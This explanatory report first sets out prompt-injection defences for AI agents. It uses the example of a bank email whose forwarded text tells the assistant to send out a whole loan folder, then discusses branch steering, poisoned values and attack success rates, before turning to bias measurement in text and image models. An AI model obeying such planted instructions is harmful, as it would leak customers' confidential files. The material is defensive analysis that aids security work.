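Suppose the loan officer writes, "Send the Hill Street valuation to the surveyor. Her address is in Tom's last email." Tom is a colleague, but his email includes a forwarded message from an outsider, which contains an instruction to send out every file in the loan folder.

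1. **Planning.** The first LLM, the planner, receives the officer's request but none of her emails. It writes a short program:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Tom")
address = ask_reader(email, "What is the surveyor's address?")
report  = find_file("Hill Street valuation")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. **Fetching the email.** Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches Tom's email and attaches a tag that records where the email came from and who may read it.
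3. **Reading.** The second LLM, the reader, receives the email and the question about the address. It has no tools. Even if it obeys the planted instruction, all it can do is return some text, which the interpreter stores as `address` with a tag for its source. The planner never sees this text.
4. **Fetching the file.** The interpreter finds the valuation. Its tag lists the people who may read it, who include the surveyor.
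5. **Checking.** Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the name of the tool, the address, the file and their tags to a *policy*, a set of rules that either allows or denies the action. The bank's policy is that a confidential file may go only to people on its list of readers. The surveyor's real address passes, and an outsider's address does not.

The planted instruction would fail even if the reader obeyed every instruction it came across, because no line of the program sends the loan folder.

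### What the design guarantees

Untrusted content cannot add, remove or reorder steps in the program. This guarantee holds only if the interpreter and the tags work correctly and the planner receives no untrusted text. If the officer pasted the outsider's message into her request, the planner would treat it as part of her instructions.

An attacker can still influence the values the program uses. The reader might return the address of a different person on the list of permitted readers, and the policy would let the valuation go to the wrong surveyor. If the officer had asked only for a summary of Tom's email, a planted sentence could make the summary false, and there would be no dangerous action for the policy to block.

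An attacker may also affect which part of a program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a graphical screen. The planner has to prepare for many possible screens, so it writes a program with many branches. A misleading screen can cause the reader to report the wrong thing, and the program then takes a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. The paper calls this *branch steering* and adds redundant checks to make it harder.

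Some plans are dangerous even without an injection. If the bank had no policy on recipients, and Tom's email gave an outsider's address as the surveyor's, a perfectly obedient assistant would send the valuation to the outsider. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* separates this problem from injection by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that runs the same program under the same checks, but whose LLM never obeys untrusted content. Any harm that both agents would do comes from the plan or the policy, so better resistance to injection would not prevent it.

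In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and Gordon (2026) give a similar design a more rigorous mathematical basis. They define a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and the label passes to anything computed from that value. They prove that untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of trusted results, and checked the proof by computer. However, the theorem does not cover information revealed by whether a program finishes. For example, if the assistant always stopped on reaching a file that mentioned a default, someone waiting for its reply could guess what the file contained.

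### What the guarantee costs

Garby and Gordon report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without those checks, CaMeL still separates planning from reading but no longer stops the program from sending a file to an address that an attacker supplied.

Their own agent always runs with its checks on, and it was as useful as CaMeL without checks, within the margin of error. Only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. Much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness therefore seems to come from its particular checks and might be avoidable. But the comparison covers one set of banking tasks, and it doesn't measure any usefulness that both systems lose by planning before they have read anything.

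That loss could be large for open-ended work. If the officer said, "Do what Tom asks in his last email", the planner could not write a useful program without knowing what Tom had asked for. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents have to revise their plans as they learn more, and acknowledges that this lets untrusted data influence the plans. It proposes a separate component to approve each plan and its policy and another to enforce the policy while the plan runs. An approver that has to judge whether a new plan is reasonable could make mistakes, so the guarantee would be weaker than CaMeL's.

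Writing every branch in advance avoids revising the plan later but makes the programs long. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, plans for graphical tasks needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that went unused in any given run.

Task completion also doesn't fully measure how much these designs reduce a system's usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* notes that research on the designs has relied mainly on this measure. A system could complete every task by asking the officer to approve each step, but that would leave her with much of the work she wanted to hand over.

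### How results depend on the setting

The best-known illustration is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that attacks on it never succeeded in a constrained coding environment but often did when it operated a graphical screen. Anthropic's system card confirms the figures, which here are for the model with extended thinking turned on:

| Setting | Safeguards | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
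|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 0% | 0% |
| | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical screen | No | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| | Yes | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The last column shows the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The percentages for the graphical screen match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in later tests. If this test also used 14, all 200 attempts failed in only three more scenarios with the safeguards than without them.

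The coding and graphical tests used different versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, so VentureBeat was wrong to describe them as the "same attack" in two settings. Anthropic had switched to a stronger version for the graphical test because the older one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The older version also failed against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, and without extended thinking it succeeded in only 7.14% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The stronger version succeeded in 85.7%. Much of the apparent gap between coding and graphical work may therefore be due to the difference between attackers.

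Anthropic also cautions that the stronger attacker had unrealistic advantages. Gray Swan had optimised it against Claude, and the scenarios were simple, with planted text that the agent could always find. Real attacks would probably succeed less often.

By July the figures for the graphical screen were much lower, but some coding attacks now succeeded. The next table gives results for two later models with extended thinking. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

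| Setting | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Graphical screen, 200 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, 10 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
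| | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards were the probes in the first two settings and the full auto mode in the browser. This may be why the safeguards made so much more difference in the browser, but the attacks also differed, since professional testers wrote the browser attacks and Shade generated the others. On the graphical screen, the probes barely protected Opus 4.8.

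More capable models were not always more resistant. In the browser without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. Extended thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Later Claude models seem to have kept or extended Opus 5's gains, but a company that builds a product on one of these models may not get the protection shown in the right-hand column. VentureBeat warned that Anthropic supplies Opus 4.8 through its API without the safeguards it uses in its own products.

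Other developers have published less. OpenAI gave a single score for resistance to known attacks through connected services in its system card for GPT-5.5, and Google gave no figure for Gemini 3. Buyers therefore cannot use the developers' documents to compare these models with Claude in the same setting.

### Whether falling attack rates amount to a solution

After the July results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* argued that the biggest security flaw in AI agents might be nearly solved, at least in Anthropic's software. Willison quotes a more limited claim from Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

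Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied the release of Opus 4.5, calls injection "far from a solved problem", even though the company's improved safeguards had cut the success rate of browser attacks on that model from 8.0% to 1.4%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Low attack success rates are arguably real progress. Someone who plants an instruction on a public web page gets perhaps one attempt at each agent that visits, so cutting the success rate from 10% to 0.1% protects 99 of every 100 users whose agents would otherwise have obeyed. Anthropic adds that repeated attempts make real attackers easier to detect. This is consistent with Schneier's view that injection cannot be prevented in general.

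Average rates are less reassuring against an attacker who picks one target and keeps trying, because that attacker needs only one success and can learn from each failure. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of real uses, that result would be consistent with about 2% of all uses being vulnerable. A better attacker can also undo an apparent gain, as the stronger version of Shade did against Opus 4.6 on the graphical screen.

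Attack success rates have not fallen with every release. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well than Opus 4.7 in coding, and that OpenAI's resistance score dropped from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If that score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Willison accepts that the laboratories' training has made attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because thousands of failed attempts do not guarantee that the next one will fail. Suppose the bank's assistants receive 100,000 malicious emails a year and obey one in a thousand. Staff can reverse the 100 successful attacks if each only moves a message to the wrong folder, but not if each sends a customer's tax return to a stranger. Reducing the success rate another tenfold would still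 expose ten customers a year.

Willison's position is stronger for actions like these. The success rate depends on attackers the bank cannot predict, but a rule that stops tax returns from leaving the bank works however persuasive the email is. The bank could apply such a rule, or require a person's approval, only for the few actions it cannot reverse, and rely on the model's training and the detectors for the rest. However, VentureBeat quotes Schneier as describing a "security trilemma" in which companies can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. Waiting for approval makes the assistant slower, and a plan fixed in advance makes it less able to respond to what it reads.

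## What bias means in generated text, and how it is measured and reduced

Bias can rarely be proved from a single output, unlike prompt injection, where one log can show that an agent obeyed a planted instruction. If the bank's LLM writes a curt refusal to a customer called Kowalski, the tone might be chance, and the next run might have produced a warmer letter. Better evidence would be that customers with foreign names get curter letters on average, or that changing only the name in a file makes the letters curter.

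*Bias* here means that a model's outputs differ systematically between groups, views or styles in a way that people judge unjustified against a stated standard. *Addressing Bias in Generative AI* (2025) defines it as systematic errors or distortions that lead to favouritism or wrong assumptions. That definition works where there is a right answer, but a story about a nurse has none, so somebody has to choose a standard before calling a set of stories distorted.

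Statisticians use the word for something else, the gap between the average value of an estimate $\hat\theta$ and the true value $\theta$:

$$\text{bias}(\hat\theta) = E[\hat\theta] - \theta$$

If a researcher picks 1,000 of a model's stories at random and counts how many are about women, the share is a statistically unbiased estimate of how often the model writes about women, even if the model makes every nurse a woman.

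### Four kinds of bias

| Kind | Example | How to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | Curter letters to customers with foreign names | Change the name and keep the file |
| Stereotyped portrayal | Stories in which nearly every nurse is a woman | Count over many stories |
| Political slant | A full case for one party's tax plan and three bullet points for its rival's | Make mirrored requests |
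| Loss of variety | The same savings advice for almost every customer | Compare many answers, from one model or several |

A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it might write every fictional nurse as a woman but respond the same way to male and female nurses who use it.

Generated text can lose variety without disadvantaging any group. This loss can be measured with entropy, the quantity behind semantic entropy. Suppose a model names its fictional nurses Sarah in 70% of stories, Maria in 20% and Emma in 10%. The entropy $H$ is 0.80, and $e^{0.80}$ is about 2.2, so the stories have about as much variety as if the model chose equally between two names. Readers want high entropy in stories like these, though it would be a warning sign in an answer about a date.

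Outputs can also become less varied across models. An applicant who gets a low rating from one employer's model can apply to another employer, but this won't help much if every employer's model has the same bias.

### Which nurses should appear in the stories

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about nurses, and the nurse is a woman in 850 of them and a man in 150. Suppose also that women make up 95% of the nurses in its training text and 85% of nurses in the workforce.

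| Standard | Share of women required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Match the training text | 95% | Fails, with 10 points too few women |
| Match the workforce | 85% | Passes |
| Equal shares | 50% | Fails, with 35 points too many women |
| No mention of gender | None | Fails in every story |

If a developer raised the share of men in these stories, the gender balance would be closer to equal but further from that of both the workforce and the training text.

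Matching the training text is roughly what pretraining aims for, but that text records what people chose to write, including their stereotypes. Matching the workforce seems more objective, but it requires choosing a country and year, and fiction need not resemble a census. Giving each group an equal share of characters applies demographic parity. This is simple for men and women but odd for religions, since a faith with a few thousand followers would get as many nurses as Christianity. Leaving gender out avoids the choice, but it makes stories awkward and is harder in languages whose grammar marks gender.

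ScienceAlert describes a study of 23,800 AI-generated animal stories in which the choice of standard matters. The animal was male in 41% of the stories and female in 2%. The other 57% gave it no gender, so most of the stories meet the last standard in the table. When a story did give a gender, the animal was male about 95% of the time. An earlier analysis of 300 popular children's books found two male animals for every female one, or about 67% male. The models amplified the skew compared with those books, though the books may not resemble the models' training data.

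### Multiple-choice questions

The best-known test of stereotypes is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. A question in its style might describe a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old trying to use a banking app, and ask which of them found it difficult, with "cannot be determined" as a third option. Without more information, only the third option is correct, and a model that picks the 80-year-old has relied on a stereotype. Another version adds that the 25-year-old could not log in, to test whether the model still picks the 80-year-old despite the evidence.

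*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ. A test on which leading models score that high can no longer distinguish between them, although it might still detect a model getting worse. Anthropic still includes BBQ in its system cards.

### Matched prompts

In a matched-prompt test, researchers change one detail of a prompt and keep the rest the same. They might submit the same loan file under the names Anna Smith and Anna Kowalska, or rewrite a customer's message in another dialect without changing the request. They have to run each version many times and check that the difference between versions is larger than the ordinary variation between runs of the same version.

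Names and dialects are imperfect tools for measuring bias. A name can suggest class, age and religion as well as ethnicity, so any of these could have caused a difference in treatment. A message rewritten in dialect may also become longer or less clear.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) applied the method to the names of countries. It gave models accounts of international conflicts that were legally equivalent but involved different countries, and compared the analyses with those for control pairs. Two Qwen3.5 models showed the largest gaps between the main pairs and the controls. Much of this came from the models rejecting the scenario's premise for one country and accepting it for the other. They did so in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model exceeded 2.8%. A test that scored only completed analyses would have missed most of this.

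### Association tests

A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. An association test uses this. Let $w$ be the vector for "nurse", $A$ a set of vectors for words such as "she" and "woman", and $B$ a set for "he" and "man". The score is

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

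where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score means that "nurse" lies closer to the female words.

Testing a model's internal associations takes little compute, but those associations may never appear in its output. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared internal associations with generated text in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*. They found a clearer match between the two in models trained to follow instructions, although the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether a bias appeared.

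Researchers can also measure associations in the finished text. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) scored generated words by how close their meanings were to warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. The models portrayed bisexual and non-binary people more negatively than others and emphasized the hardships in their lives. Any one of these portraits could be sympathetic and realistic, but the output as a whole is biased because it describes hardship much more often for one group than for another.

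### Stories from 23 models

*StereoTales* is the largest of these tests on open-ended text. Le Jeune and colleagues combined 79 attributes of a main character, such as "Jewish" or "retired", with 36 situations, such as a job interview. This made 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated into ten languages. Each of 23 models wrote one story of about 200 words per prompt in each language, for a total of roughly 650,000 stories. Three LLMs then recorded the other attributes each story gave the character.

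The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together unusually often. Their measure was *lift*:

$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 30% of Jewish characters worked in finance and 6% of all characters did, the lift would be 5. The researchers kept pairs with a lift of at least 2 that were also statistically significant. This cut-off catches rare attributes more easily than common ones. If half of all characters and 95% of nurses were women, the lift would be only 1.9, and the pair would not count.

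Lift compares a group with the model's own average, so it also picks up harmless associations, such as pensioners being retired. To separate these from harmful ones, 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 pairs that the raters considered harmful, alongside about 200 others. Larger and more capable models did no better.

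The study also provides evidence of lost variety across models. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, 12 of them associated Jewish characters with finance, and a quarter of the harmful pairs appeared in at least half of the models. Shared training data could explain these similarities.

The language of the prompt mattered too. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. For instance, English stories often described Latin American immigrants as less educated. The raters all lived in one country and about 90% were White, so they may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

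### Recognising a stereotype and writing one

In *Phare*, an earlier study of 17 models, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) compared the stereotypes in each model's stories with the same model's assessment of them. They asked in English, French and Spanish for stories about a character with one fixed attribute, such as a job in engineering. They ran each combination ten times and measured which other attributes went with the fixed one. Then they described the strongest patterns to the model that had written the stories and asked whether these were harmful stereotypes.

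A model's *self-coherency* score is the share of its own patterns that it considered acceptable. Models mostly accepted their patterns for disability and immigration status, but often rejected those for gender, religion and profession. For example, all 17 models tended to make manual workers male.

*Phare* concludes that developers have trained models to recognise bias better than to avoid it. The structure of the task may also contribute to this gap. A model writes each story separately, and a single story about a male builder is unobjectionable. The pattern appears only across the full set of stories, and the model has no information about it until the researchers describe it.

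A model that approved of every stereotype would get a self-coherency score of 100%, so a high score is not good in itself. In *StereoTales*, the 23 models agreed fairly well with human raters about which pairs were harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But they underrated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, age and religion, and slightly overrated it for gender. Education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful pairs, so a model that checked its own stories would be least reliable on some of the most common kinds of harmful stereotype.

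### Separating the world from the model

If a model gives women lower salaries than men in its stories, it may have copied a real gap, enlarged it or invented part of it. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) separates these possibilities by replacing real data with the model's output one step at a time.

One example uses an American survey of drug use to compare the share of White people who smoke marijuana every month with the share in a minority group of African-American and Hispanic people. The gap between the groups has three parts. The *direct effect* is the difference that remains between people with the same age, sex, education and income. The *indirect effect* passes through education and income. The *spurious effect* arises because the groups differ in age and sex, and group membership does not cause those differences.

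1. Plečko measures the three effects in the survey itself.
2. The model receives each real person's group, age, sex, education and income, and writes a story that reveals whether the person smokes marijuana.
3. The model receives only the group, age and sex, and makes up the education and income as well.
4. The model makes up the whole person.

A second LLM extracts the facts from each story, and Plečko measures the effects again at each step. A change at step 2 comes from the first LLM's assumption about who smokes, and a further change at step 3 comes from its assumptions about who is educated or well paid.

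The table compares two surveys with two models. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means the minority group has the higher rate. The marijuana effects come from step 3 and the diabetes effects from step 4.

| Effect | Marijuana, survey | Marijuana, Gemma 3 27B | Diabetes, survey | Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 | +4.3 | +5.7 | −1.8 |
| Indirect | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | −6.3 |
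| Spurious | +1.8 | +6.7 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Total | −1.8 | +10.6 | +3.2 | −9.7 |

Minority respondents in the survey used marijuana slightly less than White respondents, but minority characters in Gemma's stories used it much more, even compared with White characters of the same age, sex, education and income. Nobody can justify this by saying that the training data were realistic. Qwen's error about diabetes seems more favorable to the minority group, but it could do harm if a health service used the model to decide where to offer screening.

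Plečko tested ten models on these two surveys and on census data about sex and income. Where the real effect disadvantaged women or minorities, the models enlarged it in 15% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, and reversed it in 7% to 44%. In these percentages, reversing a tiny effect counts as much as reversing a large one. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers.

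The method requires people to decide in advance which variables to include and which cause which. A "direct" effect is only one that does not pass through the other included variables. If neighbourhood affected marijuana use but was not included, the direct effect estimated from the survey could include neighbourhood's influence.

### From test scores to job applications

A near-perfect BBQ score evidently does not predict unbiased stories, and it is also weak evidence of how a model would screen job applicants. BBQ rewards a model for saying that it can't tell, but an employer who wants five candidates from 200 needs a ranking. A BBQ question also has one correct answer, whereas a set of CVs usually supports several reasonable rankings. A small preference for one group can therefore change the order without producing any decision that looks wrong.

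Stories are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice questions, but neither tests a model's decisions. A model that often writes about Jewish bankers might rank Jewish applicants for a bank job above, below or level with other applicants. Aoshima and Akiyama (2026), in *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?*, therefore look for stereotypes in a wide range of decisions and assess which stereotypes are likely to lead to negative attitudes or harmful behaviour.

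An employer can best test a model for bias on the task itself, using real job descriptions and realistic CVs with the names swapped between them. The test has to be large to detect small gaps. Suppose a model shortlists 50% of applicants from one group and 47% of equally qualified applicants from another. Comparing two separate sets of CVs would require about 4,300 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Using the same CVs under both names would require fewer. Among 10,000 applicants from the second group, the gap would mean 300 fewer people shortlisted.

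### Measuring political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The overall score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

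The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare when the question was neutral or only slightly slanted. Charged questions produced more bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, which keeps this figure low. If 1% of all responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

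Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting its Republican counterpart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses to 1,350 pairs on whether both sides got similar depth, engagement and evidence.

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
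| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not quite equal, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the original grader and might favour Claude models, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85%. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

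The two companies' tests also measure different things. A model that enthusiastically agreed with every user, left or right, would do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness because it would treat both sides alike, but badly on OpenAI's test, which penalises amplifying the user's politics. Anthropic separately measures whether responses acknowledge opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its responses and Llama 4 in 31%.

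Both tests focused on American politics in English. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria in other languages and found that a model's neutrality changes with the language of the prompt. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models inform voters about German and Dutch parties. When the models had good information, they treated the German parties much alike, with scores of 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the information was vague, contradictory or missing. In the worst case, a Qwen model with no information scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. Most of the differences came from unfaithful or overconfident answers, and few from partisan judgements, so reducing hallucination in the models might narrow the gaps more than training them to be neutral.

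Slant can also exist before a model answers any question. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives a text low probability:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = p(x)^{-1/D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts by far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts by social democrats. The pattern was much the same before and after instruction tuning, which suggests that it comes from pretraining.

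Lerner and Yvon assume that a fair model would give every political group's texts equal probability. That is debatable, because the texts of a party that uses unusual words would have high perplexity even in a model with no political slant. But they also found that perplexity correlates with measures of translation quality, so differences in perplexity between groups may affect users.

### What neutrality requires

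These measurements have become part of a political dispute. When Anthropic published its test in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI".

Critics of "woke AI" object that developers build their own politics into a product that people use as a source of information. They think an assistant should give the facts and leave the judgement to the user, and that a developer who makes half of all fictional nurses men is misrepresenting reality to suit a preference. Some evidence supports their suspicion of a slant, including the perplexity of nationalist texts and the greater effect of charged liberal questions on the answers in OpenAI's test.

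Their opponents reply that an uncorrected model is not neutral, because its training text contains the prejudices and preoccupations of the people who wrote it. They add that treating two claims equally is misleading when the evidence favours one. They also worry that a government that defines neutrality can press developers to adopt its opinions.

Both sides are partly right, and they disagree partly about which standard to apply. Someone who wants the nurses in stories to match the workforce and someone who wants equal shares can read the same stories and accuse each other of bias, and more careful measurement won't settle which standard to use.

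People agree more on how models should handle direct political questions. Few object if a model states established facts accurately and argues either side's case well on request. It is harder to decide which questions are open. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Both rules require someone to judge whether a consensus exists or a viewpoint is legitimate. This is easy for the shape of the Earth but much harder for the effects of immigration on wages, a factual question that has become a test of political loyalty.

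Balance is also harder to define outside a two-party system. A model that explains German politics could give every party equal space, which small parties would prefer, or give each party space in proportion to its votes.

### Changing the data and the training

If a bias comes from the training text, developers can remove some of that text or give more weight to other parts. This addresses the cause, but developers must choose a reference distribution for every attribute, and a filter that deletes hostile text about a minority may also delete what members of that minority wrote about the hostility. Adding more text is not enough, as *StereoTales* found no clear relation between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations.

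Developers can also change what post-training rewards. Anthropic's character training, for example, rewards responses that fit a written list of traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

Lerner and Yvon measured the probability a model assigns to a party's texts, so their results are only weak evidence that such training achieves little. A model can assign a manifesto a low probability and still summarise it fairly. The lower bias scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 models are better evidence that developers can change a model's behaviour, although those models differed from their predecessors in many other ways.

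The side effects depend on what the training rewards. A model can become neutral by refusing to discuss politics, so both companies count refusals. Training that concentrates on a few familiar topics may not affect others, which would explain why the models in *StereoTales* were strict about gender and lenient about income and age.

### Instructions

The easiest way to reduce bias is to add instructions to the prompt, but their effect depends on the wording. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters and one that forbade stereotypes. Forbidding stereotypes reduced harmful associations, but encouraging diversity made little difference.

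Prompt details unrelated to fairness can also change the result. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), models wrote mostly about men when the prompt gave no character traits. Adding traits unrelated to gender reduced the skew, while adding several stereotypically male ones increased it. If a bank tested its prompt for bias and then added a sentence about ambition, it could therefore no longer rely on the test.

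### Editing internal features

Engineers can also weaken or strengthen components inside the network, as Ferrando and colleagues did with those that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names. To reduce bias, they would look for a component that represents gender and weaken its influence on, for example, the model's choice of occupation.

Weakening a component to reduce bias can cause other errors, because one component can serve several purposes. A model with a weaker representation of gender might write about more male nurses but misidentify who "she" refers to in a story, or fail to account for the possibility that a patient is pregnant.

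### Keeping the differences that matter

Any remedy for bias that makes groups look alike can hide a real difference between them. In the survey that Plečko used, minority respondents had a higher risk of diabetes even at the same age, income and weight. A health assistant that ignored this difference in order to treat everyone equally would give worse advice to the minority patients it was trying to protect.

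*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) proposes removing only the effects that a user considers unjustified. In its example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment service. She supplies each applicant's sex and age, and the system fills in education, employment and salary. She wants to remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect that passes through education.

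Suppose that in the population the direct effect lowers women's salaries by £8,000 and their education raises them by £3,000, so that women earn £5,000 less than men on average. A method that equalised the averages would erase the effect of education as well as the direct effect. Removing only the direct effect, as she asked, would leave women earning £3,000 more than men.

The system takes real population data, removes the chosen effects, and draws each applicant's education, employment and salary from the adjusted data. The LLM then writes the story around those facts. The same adjustment works when a user gives the salary and asks for the applicant's sex, which requires inferring a cause from its effect.

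Okanović and colleagues prove that their method eliminates the discriminatory effects when the analyst chooses to remove all of them. The proof applies to the adjusted population and depends on correct causal assumptions. It does not cover the LLM's prose, which could still describe a woman as less ambitious than a man with the same job and salary. The analyst also has to decide which effects are justified. If girls in the population had been discouraged from studying engineering, keeping the effect of education would also keep the result of that discouragement.

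## Bias in image generators, and attempts to correct it

A story about a doctor need not mention the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but a picture usually shows them. If the prompt leaves these details out, the image generator fills them in. Clothing can hide some of them. In *T2I-BiasBench*, Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a doctor performing surgery, and masks and gowns concealed the doctor's gender in 42% of the pictures. Most prompts don't lead to pictures that hide gender, so a developer who would like stories to leave it unmentioned can't expect the same of pictures and has to accept some mix of men and women.

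### A hundred loan officers

Suppose the bank wants to know how its image generator depicts loan officers.

1. It writes several neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a loan officer" and "a person working as a loan officer", because a single phrasing can be misleading.
2. It generates many pictures from each prompt, with different starting noise, and keeps them all. Say it ends up with 100.
3. People or a classifier label each picture with the traits that a viewer would perceive. Say they count 18 women and 82 men.
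4. The bank compares this mix with a reference distribution.

With 100 pictures, the margin of error on the 18% is about 7.5 percentage points either way. The skew depends on the reference. The figures for the workforce and the training pictures here are invented:

| Reference | Women in the reference | Skew in the generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 32 points too few women |
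| The workforce | 55% | 37 points too few |
| Training pictures of loan officers | 35% | 17 points too few |

To measure bias amplification, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compare how far the generated pictures and the training pictures each lie from an equal split. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, then

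$$A = |G-50| - |T-50| = |18-50| - |35-50| = 17$$

A positive result means the generator has enlarged the skew in its training data. The formula fails if the skew changes direction. An occupation with women in 82% of its training images and 18% of its generated images would score zero, so Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out.

Other researchers use "amplification" for different quantities. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, use "amplification gap" for the difference between the pictures and the US workforce. Jaiswal and colleagues add up each group's distance from an equal share and treat a total above 1 as proof that a model exaggerates its training data, although their formula doesn't include the training data. They also report a total of 0.00 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the surgery prompt, but every doctor it drew for that prompt was a woman. With their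 three labels (male, female and unknown), the formula gives 1.33, the highest possible value.

### Errors in the labels and the references

A generated person has no gender or ethnicity beyond what viewers perceive, so a label can only predict what they would see. Most studies assign labels with a classifier that has only two gender categories. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which was trained mainly on real photographs. One of them checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48, which is consistent with an error rate from 0.5% to 14%. Errors in that range hardly matter for programmers, who were men in at least 97% of the pictures, but they could change the result for a job with nearly equal numbers of men and women.

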